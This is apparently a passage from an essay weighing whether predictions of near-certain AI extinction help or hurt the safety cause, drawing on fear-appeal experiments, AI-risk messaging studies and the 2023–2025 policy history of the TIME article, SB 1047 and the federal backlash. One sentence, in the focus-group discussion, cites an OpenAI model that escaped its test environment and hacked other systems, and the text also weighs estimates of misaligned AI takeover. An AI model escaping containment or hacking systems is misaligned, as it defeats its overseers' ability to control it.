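AI safety as a whole grew quickly too. By one count, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 300 full-time technical workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Non-technical staff, mostly in policy, governance and advocacy, rose from about 100 to 500. The detailed count of technical workers for 2025 was 620, which is 28 percent more than the 484 implied by the analyst's 2022 projection. The figures are rough because they leave out some Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without using the label.

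Plenty of people still wanted to join the field in 2026. Many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and a review that April estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one during the year. But the field was still small compared with the AI industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

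Changes in funding are harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder at the time, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave around $1 billion in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, but that total includes causes such as global health. The bulletin's compiler could add up only the public AI grants and didn't know how much Coefficient had given privately, so the two figures don't show how fast its AI safety funding grew. A fund that started with $10 million in 2023 was spending its remaining money by 2026.

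The technical share of staff fell from three-quarters in 2022 to just over half in 2025. This fits the worry that pessimism steers people out of research and into policy, but there are other explanations. The European Union's AI Office accounted for about 50 of the non-technical staff, while MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI, which all campaign to halt the development of superintelligence, had about 35 between them. The number of technical staff also doubled over the same period, so research didn't shrink as policy work grew.

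This growth can't show that the message repelled nobody. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave many people a reason to take AI seriously, regardless of what Yudkowsky said. The 2025 count of 600 technical workers is consistent with either a net loss or a net gain from declarations of near-certain doom. If the declarations brought 50 people into technical work and kept 150 out, the field would have had 700 technical workers without the declarations. If they brought in 200 and kept nobody out, it would have had only 400.

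The seniority of the people who stayed away also matters. The April 2026 review found plenty of promising beginners but too few experienced researchers to supervise them. The field turns away most fellowship applicants, so it can easily replace a discouraged student, but it would struggle to replace a senior ML researcher who decides that the whole subject is a cult. Better evidence would come from senior researchers who considered safety work and turned it down. They could be asked what put them off, and whether they would have reacted differently to a colleague who put the risk at 20 percent.

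## What experiments show about frightening and hopeless messages

Most people who hear that AI will kill everyone will never work on alignment, so the warning helps only if some of them do something else, such as support a law or write to a legislator. Critics of the pessimists expect a hopeless message to make people stop listening. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about health, and newer experiments cover climate change and AI.

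### Threat first, then efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to a frightening message. They first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. Anyone who finds the threat trivial or unlikely ignores the message.

People who are frightened then judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it. A smoker might be sure that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that they can quit.

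If the recommended action seems both useful and possible, people try to control the danger, usually by taking the advice. Otherwise they try to control their fear. Witte drew on an older theory that separated these two responses, according to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three ways of controlling fear that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, turn on the person frightening them, or avoid the subject and play down the threat.

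Under this model, a more frightening message should lead to more action when efficacy is high and more denial when it is low. The model therefore predicts that people will respond differently to conditional and unconditional claims of doom.

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" implies that not building it would save everyone. Suppose a listener expects companies to build superintelligence unless governments stop them, and believes that a halt would remove the danger. If the listener accepts a 95 percent chance of death from superintelligence, a halt would cut their risk by 95 percentage points. If they accept only 25 percent, it would cut their risk by 25. A near-certain conditional claim therefore makes the threat look worse and a halt look more useful. (It also makes alignment research look less useful, since it implies that the research will almost certainly fail.)

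But a nurse or a shopkeeper won't learn from the claim how to stop an AI company. They may accept the threat and the solution but still feel helpless unless the speaker suggests something they can do. An unconditional claim is worse, because it implies that nothing anyone does will work.

| Message | Threat | Would anything work? | Can the listener help? | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
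| "AI might cause problems one day" | Low | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Ignore it |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | High | Yes, not building it | Unclear | Depends on the listener |
| The same claim, plus a treaty to support and a legislator to write to | High | Yes | Yes | Act |
| "We are all going to die" | High | No | No | Deny or avoid it |

"Death with dignity" also makes some sense under this model, since it gave people a goal they could still achieve.

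### Fear appeals in health research

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

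| Type of message or comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

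An effect of 0.29 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message moved further towards its advice than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two versions of the efficacy prediction. The strong version, which is closer to what critics of doom messages fear, is that frightening people without reassuring them about efficacy will backfire. The weak version is that the message will only work less well. The results supported the weak version. Messages without an efficacy statement worked about half as well, and fear appeals did not backfire on average in any condition the researchers examined. Raising fear from moderate to high made no clear difference, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include real harm.

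This supports using conditional warnings, but it's weak evidence about unconditional ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a fear appeal as a message about the harm that will come to people *if they don't follow its advice*. Telling people that no advice will help falls outside that definition. Leaving out an efficacy statement is also much milder than denying efficacy. For example, smokers who see a poster of a diseased lung already know that people can quit, even if the poster doesn't mention it.

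Some of the pooled experiments varied efficacy directly, and their results look more like Witte's prediction. In one by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message had an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high and almost none when it was low. Two others, by Self and Rogers and by Smalec and Klingle, found effects of −0.55 and −0.60 when efficacy was low and large positive effects when it was high. But the low-efficacy samples in those two had only 42 and 22 people, and an experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues found slightly more benefit without the efficacy message.

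Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that opponents argue they trigger defensive reactions and rarely work. Some messages may also backfire even if fear appeals work on average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* suggests that messages may be more likely to backfire when people feel unable to follow the advice.

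Changing what people do is harder than changing what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

### Gloom about the climate

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was an illustrated "doom and gloom" account of climate change. It told readers worried about polar bears and rising seas that they had barely begun to imagine what might happen within a young adult's lifetime. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

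The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share a climate post on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other message in the experiment. It did so even among people who mostly doubted climate change. The post was fairly hopeful, since it recommended eating less meat and dairy as an easy way to fight climate change, and agreeing to share it took almost no effort.

Participants could then do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid to plant a tree. People who had read the gloomy message finished fewer pages than the control group.

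The messages and exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so the reduction may be partly because people had less patience left for the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other ten interventions increased tree planting, but the gloomy message still didn't. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have thought a few trees were pointless against such a large problem, as the efficacy model would predict, but they didn't test this explanation.

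The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. A message about successful collective action, such as the effort to restore the ozone layer, increased support among people with moderate to high belief. These effects were small. Even the most effective intervention, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, raised average policy support by only 2.6 percentage points.

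These results suggest that alarming messages spread well but don't necessarily lead to more demanding action. They are weaker evidence about hopelessness, because the message described terrors as possible rather than certain, which left more room for hope than a 99 percent chance of extinction does.

The share of Australians who thought it was too late to deal with global warming rose from 15 percent in 2006 to 28 percent in 2019, according to a poll cited in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation* (Szumer, 2021). The poll can't show whether gloomy messages caused the rise, or whether people who held this view did less as a result.

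Giving people a personal task may not be enough to motivate them either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of climate messages, found that telling people about their own carbon footprints didn't change their behaviour. People can know how much they contribute to a problem without believing that their own effort will help solve it.

### The case against compulsory hope

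The climate scientist Michael Mann has argued that fatalism may now do more harm than denying climate change. Others think campaigners who insist on hope make honest conversation impossible. Szumer quotes the writer Mary Annaïse Heglar, who accuses climate campaigners of "tone-policing" because they demand hope and forbid alarm.

The official tone of climate organisations didn't help Szumer when he was frightened. They called the prospect of tipping points "worrying", while he couldn't have brunch with friends without imagining the end of the world. He took comfort in the writer Roy Scranton, who says that our civilisation is already dead. Szumer thinks that people who find no emotional support among activists will turn to writers like Scranton, so campaigners who insist on hope may lose the people they are trying to keep.

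But he points out that political choices could still make the difference between 1.5 and 4 degrees of warming, and says he would shout from the rooftops if he thought everyone was doomed.

The experiments measured how strangers react to a message, not what happens to frightened people when their own movement discourages them from speaking, so they don't refute Szumer's argument. The efficacy model also doesn't require optimism, because a speaker can say that things will probably go terribly and still name the action most likely to help. Honesty and efficacy conflict most for someone who believes that nothing will work. They can't offer listeners efficacy without lying, so they have to choose between a discouraging message and silence.

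### Tests of messages about AI

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none.

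The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests. It didn't recur in the third experiment, where people in every group thought present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

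*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people of which themes make people want to act. Extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. The think tank behind the paper worked with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, according to CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization*.

The result is a problem for anyone who campaigns on extinction, including moderates. It can't show that near-certainty is the cause, because the test compared extinction with other subjects, not a 99 percent chance of extinction with a 20 percent chance. People may find extinction less believable or more remote than losing a job. People who become active over a threat to jobs may also have no interest in stopping superintelligence, as PauseAI found when it tried to recruit people through complaints about art and copyright.

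For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger gave 1,200 Americans fearful, hopeful or mixed articles about existential risk from AI and compared their responses with those of a control group. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. The hopeful one increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work, which fits the efficacy model. But fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, which is closer to what the pessimists want. Roniger wrote the articles herself and acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion.

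*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports another experiment, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable individuals raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. The death of everyone on Earth may also be hard to picture, though the experiment didn't test this.

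The order of the argument may matter as well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions. A case for safety guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised catastrophe. This suggests that people may accept a warning about extinction at the end of an argument even if they would reject it at the start, though focus groups are small and this was not a randomized comparison.

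The study closest to the pessimists' message had no control group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes and took audience questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies faced little outside interference.

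Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, though these figures are the midpoints of broad ranges. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and most people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one.

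The event evidently didn't put off most of the people who stayed and answered. But they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, were already far more worried than the public, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. About 180 people attended, and 40 completed only the first survey, so nobody knows whether the talk repelled any of them. Kestin and Soares asked about risk, confidence and whether reducing the danger should be a global priority, but not whether people felt able to help. They also didn't check later whether anyone had acted.

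None of these studies varied the stated probability while keeping everything else the same. A better experiment would test four versions of one message. Two would put the chance of extinction at 20 percent and two at 95 percent, and one of each pair would add a way to prevent extinction and something the reader could do. Researchers could then count how many people wrote to a legislator over the next month. If 2 percent wrote after one version and 3 percent after another, the experiment would need about 3,800 people per version, or some 15,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

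### How far the health and climate results apply to AI

Most health campaigns recommend something people can do to protect themselves whatever others do, such as getting vaccinated. Nobody can protect themselves from a superintelligence alone, so efficacy depends on believing that governments can stop its development and that ordinary people can influence governments. Messages about the environment and society are more like warnings about AI. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, these messages had an average effect of 0.24, but this estimate is based on only 13 samples and has a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.45.

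The advantage of one-time actions may still apply. Asking someone to send a single letter is probably more realistic than asking them to campaign for years, though a worldwide halt would require both.

Listeners also have more reason to doubt a claim about AI doom than a warning about smoking, because doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, while experts disagree widely about extinction from AI. A frightened listener can escape the fear by deciding that the speaker is a crank, and can easily find an expert who agrees. In the climate experiment, gloomy messages reduced policy support among people who weren't already convinced. Participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 on a 100-point scale. If fewer people are convinced about extinction from AI, a gloomy message may put off a larger share of its audience.

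Most of these experiments also lasted only minutes. In about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report timing, researchers measured the result on the same day. Effects were at least as large in the few samples measured more than two weeks later, so the effect of a single frightening message doesn't necessarily fade quickly. But hearing one such message is very different from hearing for years that everyone is about to die, and a listener who acts at first may lose heart later.

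A message that raises support for AI policy may not raise support for the policy pessimists want, which is much closer to a ban. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that American voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. Their support for oversight held up when pollsters changed the wording, and most questions presented each option alongside the strongest objection to it.

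Public support doesn't guarantee a law, either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that EU lawmakers have delayed and cut back key parts of the AI Act despite public concern.

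## Alarm and backlash in government, 2023 to 2025

Few officials can check an argument about superintelligence, so they also judge the person who makes it. They may leave a meeting more worried about AI but less willing to invite the speaker back.

### How one warning can raise concern and lower trust

An invented example shows how this can happen to someone who reasons correctly. A legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is a grave danger. A speaker she knows nothing about tells her that catastrophe is near-certain. She thinks he is equally likely to be an alarmist, who would say this whatever the facts, or a careful speaker, who would say it 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 5 percent of the time if it isn't.

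The chance that a careful speaker would say "near-certain" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5 percent. An alarmist is sure to say it, so her overall chance of hearing it was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135, or 56.75 percent. Bayes' rule then gives her new beliefs:

- The danger is real: 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5675 = 16.7 percent
- The speaker is careful: 0.5 × 0.135 / 0.5675 = 11.9 percent

Her belief in the danger has risen from 10 to about 17 percent, while her confidence that the speaker is careful has fallen from 50 to about 12 percent. If he now gave an equally extreme warning about an unrelated danger that she also put at 10 percent, her estimate would rise only to 11 percent.

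The result depends on what she thought beforehand.

| Her starting beliefs | Belief in the danger | Trust that the speaker is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Danger 10%, trust 50% | Rises to 17% | Falls to 12% |
| Danger 10%, trust 90% | Rises to 41% | Falls to 55% |
| Danger 50%, trust 50% | Rises to 64% | Falls to 32% |

A speaker known for being careful can shift a listener's view much more than a stranger can with the same words, though he also loses some of that reputation. A stranger loses less credibility if the listener is already worried.

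Speaking more mildly would have a drawback too. The listener would know at once that the speaker wasn't an alarmist, because alarmists in this example are never mild. But her belief in the danger would fall to about 1 percent, because a careful person who saw a real danger would usually have spoken more strongly. Pessimists have a similar worry about colleagues who soften their views for officials.

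### The TIME article reaches the White House

In late March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little. His TIME article of March 29 proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with a falling limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent large training runs.

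The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News (identified in Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs*, The Independent) raised both documents at the White House. He first asked whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted (official transcript, White House, 2023, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*). Jean-Pierre gave a sober answer about the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an ongoing "comprehensive process."

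Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". The room laughed, and so did she. "It sounds crazy", Doocy said. "But is it?" She repeated that there was a comprehensive process, said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to something "a little more serious", Russia's detention of an American journalist.

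The two questions are roughly comparable because the same reporter asked the same official both of them a few minutes apart. The prediction of death got laughter and the letter didn't, but her account of what the government was doing hardly changed. Doocy's phrasing also invited a laugh. Within a day, Yudkowsky had brought human extinction to the attention of the president's spokeswoman, which may be worth some ridicule. On April 4 a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be", as Miller (2023) reported in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*.

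Hostile coverage concentrated on the policy. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and Pirate Wires ran *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. Yudkowsky responded within two days, defending lawful force by states and saying he had never suggested using nuclear weapons first. He meant that allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

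That is what the article says, and readers who reported a call for nuclear strikes were wrong. The Vice headline is harder to dismiss, because Yudkowsky had written that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Someone who thinks AI will otherwise kill everybody can defend that ranking, but a reader who puts the danger at 10 percent will probably find it appalling. In his clarification he also wrote "I expect that we all die" and said he didn't expect governments to adopt the proposal.

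Someone sent the article to four friends outside the field and got a mixed response. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, since experts considered the danger real. Another agreed that AI needed safeguards but found the article overwrought. The second friend reacted like the invented legislator, but four people are too few to generalize from.

### Milder words and better-known names

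Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no policy. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the two most cited computer scientists and the writers of several standard AI textbooks among the signatories.

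This time the White House's response was sober. John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, said the government took the issue "extremely seriously", according to Fox News. His words were close to what Jean-Pierre had said between laughs. The milder wording may explain the change in tone, but the signatories were also far more eminent than Yudkowsky, and the government had had two more months to think about AI. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of the leading AI companies in early May.

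The statement's influence is easier to see in Britain. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted it in full that October. He told the public that they didn't need to lose sleep over the risk, that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the danger. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

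Sunak's hedging didn't spare him from mockery. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested that "Dr Doom" was an apt nickname for him at certain points in the speech. Some of the ridicule that critics attribute to near-certainty is evidently a response to the subject itself, even when a speaker hedges.

The following week Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. The UK government announced that they had agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either deliberate misuse or problems in controlling the technology. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording about a B+ and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or everyone's death. That same week Biden signed an executive order requiring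 developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Pessimists could claim some credit for this. An extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable, and the one-sentence statement may have seemed tame after the TIME article. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with ChatGPT having already frightened people. Sunak cited the statement and the companies, not Yudkowsky. Governments agreed to testing, reporting and further meetings, far short of the halt the pessimists wanted.

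### The veto in California

SB 1047, the California bill whose defeat Soares and his friend interpreted differently, was the first serious attempt at a binding American law to prevent AI catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take safety measures, and could have been held liable if they didn't and their technology caused major harm.

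The state senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Bustamante. In August Wiener weakened it on the industry's advice, dropping a proposed new regulator and the penalty for perjury. The assembly then passed it by 48 to 16, and the senate approved the changes by 30 to 9, eight more votes against than in May even though the bill was now milder.

The technology industry campaigned hard against California's AI safety bill before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though some in the industry supported it. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described the lobbying as intense. Hollywood celebrities and members of Congress also pressed Newsom. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that people had called the bill everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian".

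At a technology conference that September, Newsom said that California dominated AI and that he didn't want to lose that position. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. But the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted him as saying he felt a deep responsibility to address "some of those more extreme concerns", which he said even AI's biggest promoters shared.

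Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

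In the letter, Newsom doesn't blame the bill's supporters for sounding extreme, though his stated reasons may not be his real ones. Thad Kousser, a political scientist who spoke to KQED, guessed that officials in Sacramento heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous, couldn't judge the matter for themselves, and took the safer course. If he is right, Newsom resembles the invented legislator, except that he was swayed by alarm about the economy.

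Anyone who warns of an unprecedented catastrophe has trouble meeting the demand for empirical evidence, because there is no previous case to point to. A moderate who puts the risk at 10 percent has the same trouble.

### Washington turns to opportunity

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous summer, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. In February Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit, a successor to the one at Bletchley, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the United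 States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Officials, like people on social media, began using "doomer" as an insult. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, posted that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that under those narratives one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, whereas competing models were staying close together.

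Congress was less hostile to regulation than the White House. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In September, a year after his veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

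### Whom to blame for the backlash

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei blamed the backlash on some of the people who had warned loudest. He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, the least sensible voices rose to the top, often through sensational social media accounts. He accused them of using language that recalled religion or science fiction and of calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He said it had been clear even then that "a backlash was inevitable", and that the issue would become culturally polarised and then gridlocked.

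He used "doomerism" to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risk. He still considered the world much closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023, and criticised American policymakers who denied that AI carried any risks. He advised people to acknowledge uncertainty, argue for limited rules first, and seek stronger ones if the evidence supported them. He thought that insisting no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake would only provoke a backlash.

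Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Amodei was wrong about the cause of the backlash. He attributed it mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful people with money at stake, and said their own language was at least as religious. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom he considers an architect of that effort, had called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". Mowshowitz also blamed the passage of time, because people took the fact that they were still alive as proof that the warnings were overblown.

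He also objected to the label "doomerism", calling it a slur that lowers the status of anyone much more worried than Amodei, and endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt agreed that some people who think the risk is very high are unreasonable and sensationalist, but he considered the view itself reasonable and put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40 percent. He thought Amodei had conflated holding this view with being unreasonable and sensationalist, and compared this to judging everyone who thinks the risk is low by the most sensationalist people on that side.

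That criticism is fair because Amodei named nobody. A reader can't tell whether he meant Yudkowsky, Greenblatt, or anonymous accounts that nobody in government had heard of. His claim about the backlash is plausible for some of these and silly for others.

Mowshowitz also complained that when warnings are too restrained, "no one hears what you are saying". Amodei had written of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI could take over and kill everyone, and Mowshowitz thought this made the warning easy to ignore for people who didn't want to hear it. He conceded that his own side had made mistakes. He had opposed the 2023 pause letter at the time, and thought several proposed laws would have covered models that were too small.

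Both men have a stake in the answer. Amodei runs a company that regulation would bind, and Mowshowitz belongs to the group that Amodei blames. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had used its preference for narrow rules against SB 1047, a bill he thought was already narrow. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

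If extreme language caused the backlash, officials should have turned against AI safety after hearing it, even where no company stood to lose money. Opposition driven by economic interests should instead have appeared when a costly rule came close to passing, regardless of the language its supporters used.

The timing in California supports Mowshowitz's view. The TIME article was more than a year old when the state senate voted on SB 1047, and only one senator voted against the bill. Opposition grew over the summer, during the industry's campaign. In Washington, government action on AI increased in the months after the article.

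Rules that have little to do with extinction have also met resistance, so backlash doesn't depend on predictions of doom. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 after companies objected. Lawmakers have also weakened the European Union's AI Act, which mostly concerns more ordinary harms. The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state laws would have covered almost every kind of AI rule.

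SB 53 is also a problem for Amodei's argument. Newsom signed it in the same month that Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SB 53 required less of companies than SB 1047 had, and Anthropic endorsed it. The bill's content and the industry's attitude seem to have mattered more to Newsom than how alarming the public debate was.

Some evidence supports Amodei. Andreessen was calling AI risk a cult by June 2023, long before SB 1047 existed, so hostility to the movement's manner wasn't just a response to that bill. Sacks attacked "Doomer narratives" because they were an easy target. A lobbyist trying to defeat a modest bill will find it useful to quote somebody who wants to bomb data centres. Both accounts can therefore be partly true, with companies supplying the motive and the money, and the pessimists some of the material.

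In Paris, Vance suggested another reason for distrust when he said that governments should ask whether safety regulations requested by a massive incumbent would benefit the public or the incumbent. That suspicion applies more to the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement, including Amodei, than to Yudkowsky. Sunak had found the statement persuasive because of its famous signatories, but their involvement made warnings look self-serving to Vance.

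The 2024 election is the most obvious cause of the 2025 shift in federal AI policy. Republicans had their own reasons for undoing Biden's policies, and both parties worried about losing to China. The new policy depended on who won, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for the backlash. Ninety-nine senators voted the same way on the year's most contested AI question, so "gridlocked" is too strong as well.

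Better evidence would come from the officials themselves. Researchers could ask legislative staff, in confidence, which people and arguments had put them off, and compare the answers with records of who had lobbied their offices. They could also run an experiment in which some staff read an industry letter against a modest safety bill and others read the same letter with a quotation from the TIME article added. If support for the bill was the same in both groups, that would cast serious doubt on Amodei's account.

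### Crying wolf

Mowshowitz's point about the passage of time is an old objection to sounding the alarm. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it with Yudkowsky just after the TIME article appeared. Patel said calling for a stop was like crying wolf, because existing systems weren't dangerous yet. He asked why Yudkowsky didn't wait until GPT-6 to draw on the public's willingness to act.

Yudkowsky replied that neither he nor the signatories of the open letter had called existing systems dangerous. He had heard that ordinary people were already open to stopping, and he distrusted clever schemes for timing an appeal. He had no idea what GPT-5 would be like, so he couldn't count on a better moment to speak. His reply answers the charge that he gave a false alarm, but listeners who remember only "everyone will die" may still think he gave one if a few years pass without a catastrophe.

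A period without catastrophe should count more against a forecast of early catastrophe than against a forecast of a later one. Suppose an official gives a 20 percent chance that a pessimist's theory is right, and the theory implied a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by now. If none has happened, the official's confidence in the theory should fall only to about 18 percent. If the theory had implied a 90 percent chance by now, that confidence should fall to about 2 percent. When pessimists give no date, many listeners will assume an early one.

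Valentine, who helped found a training organisation close to MIRI, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that people worried about AI seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt much as it did in mid-2025. He compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. He didn't ask anyone to change course before 2028, and he had pre-ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

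Valentine complained that the community had spent two decades trying to frighten people into action. He argued that this makes sense in a burning house, but that in one sinking slowly into quicksand it leaves everybody exhausted and no safer. His parents had lived through warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, then warnings about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, and greeted each new one with "This again". He suspected that some of the dread about AI expressed old personal pain, though he admitted he might be wrong and the idea would be hard to disprove.

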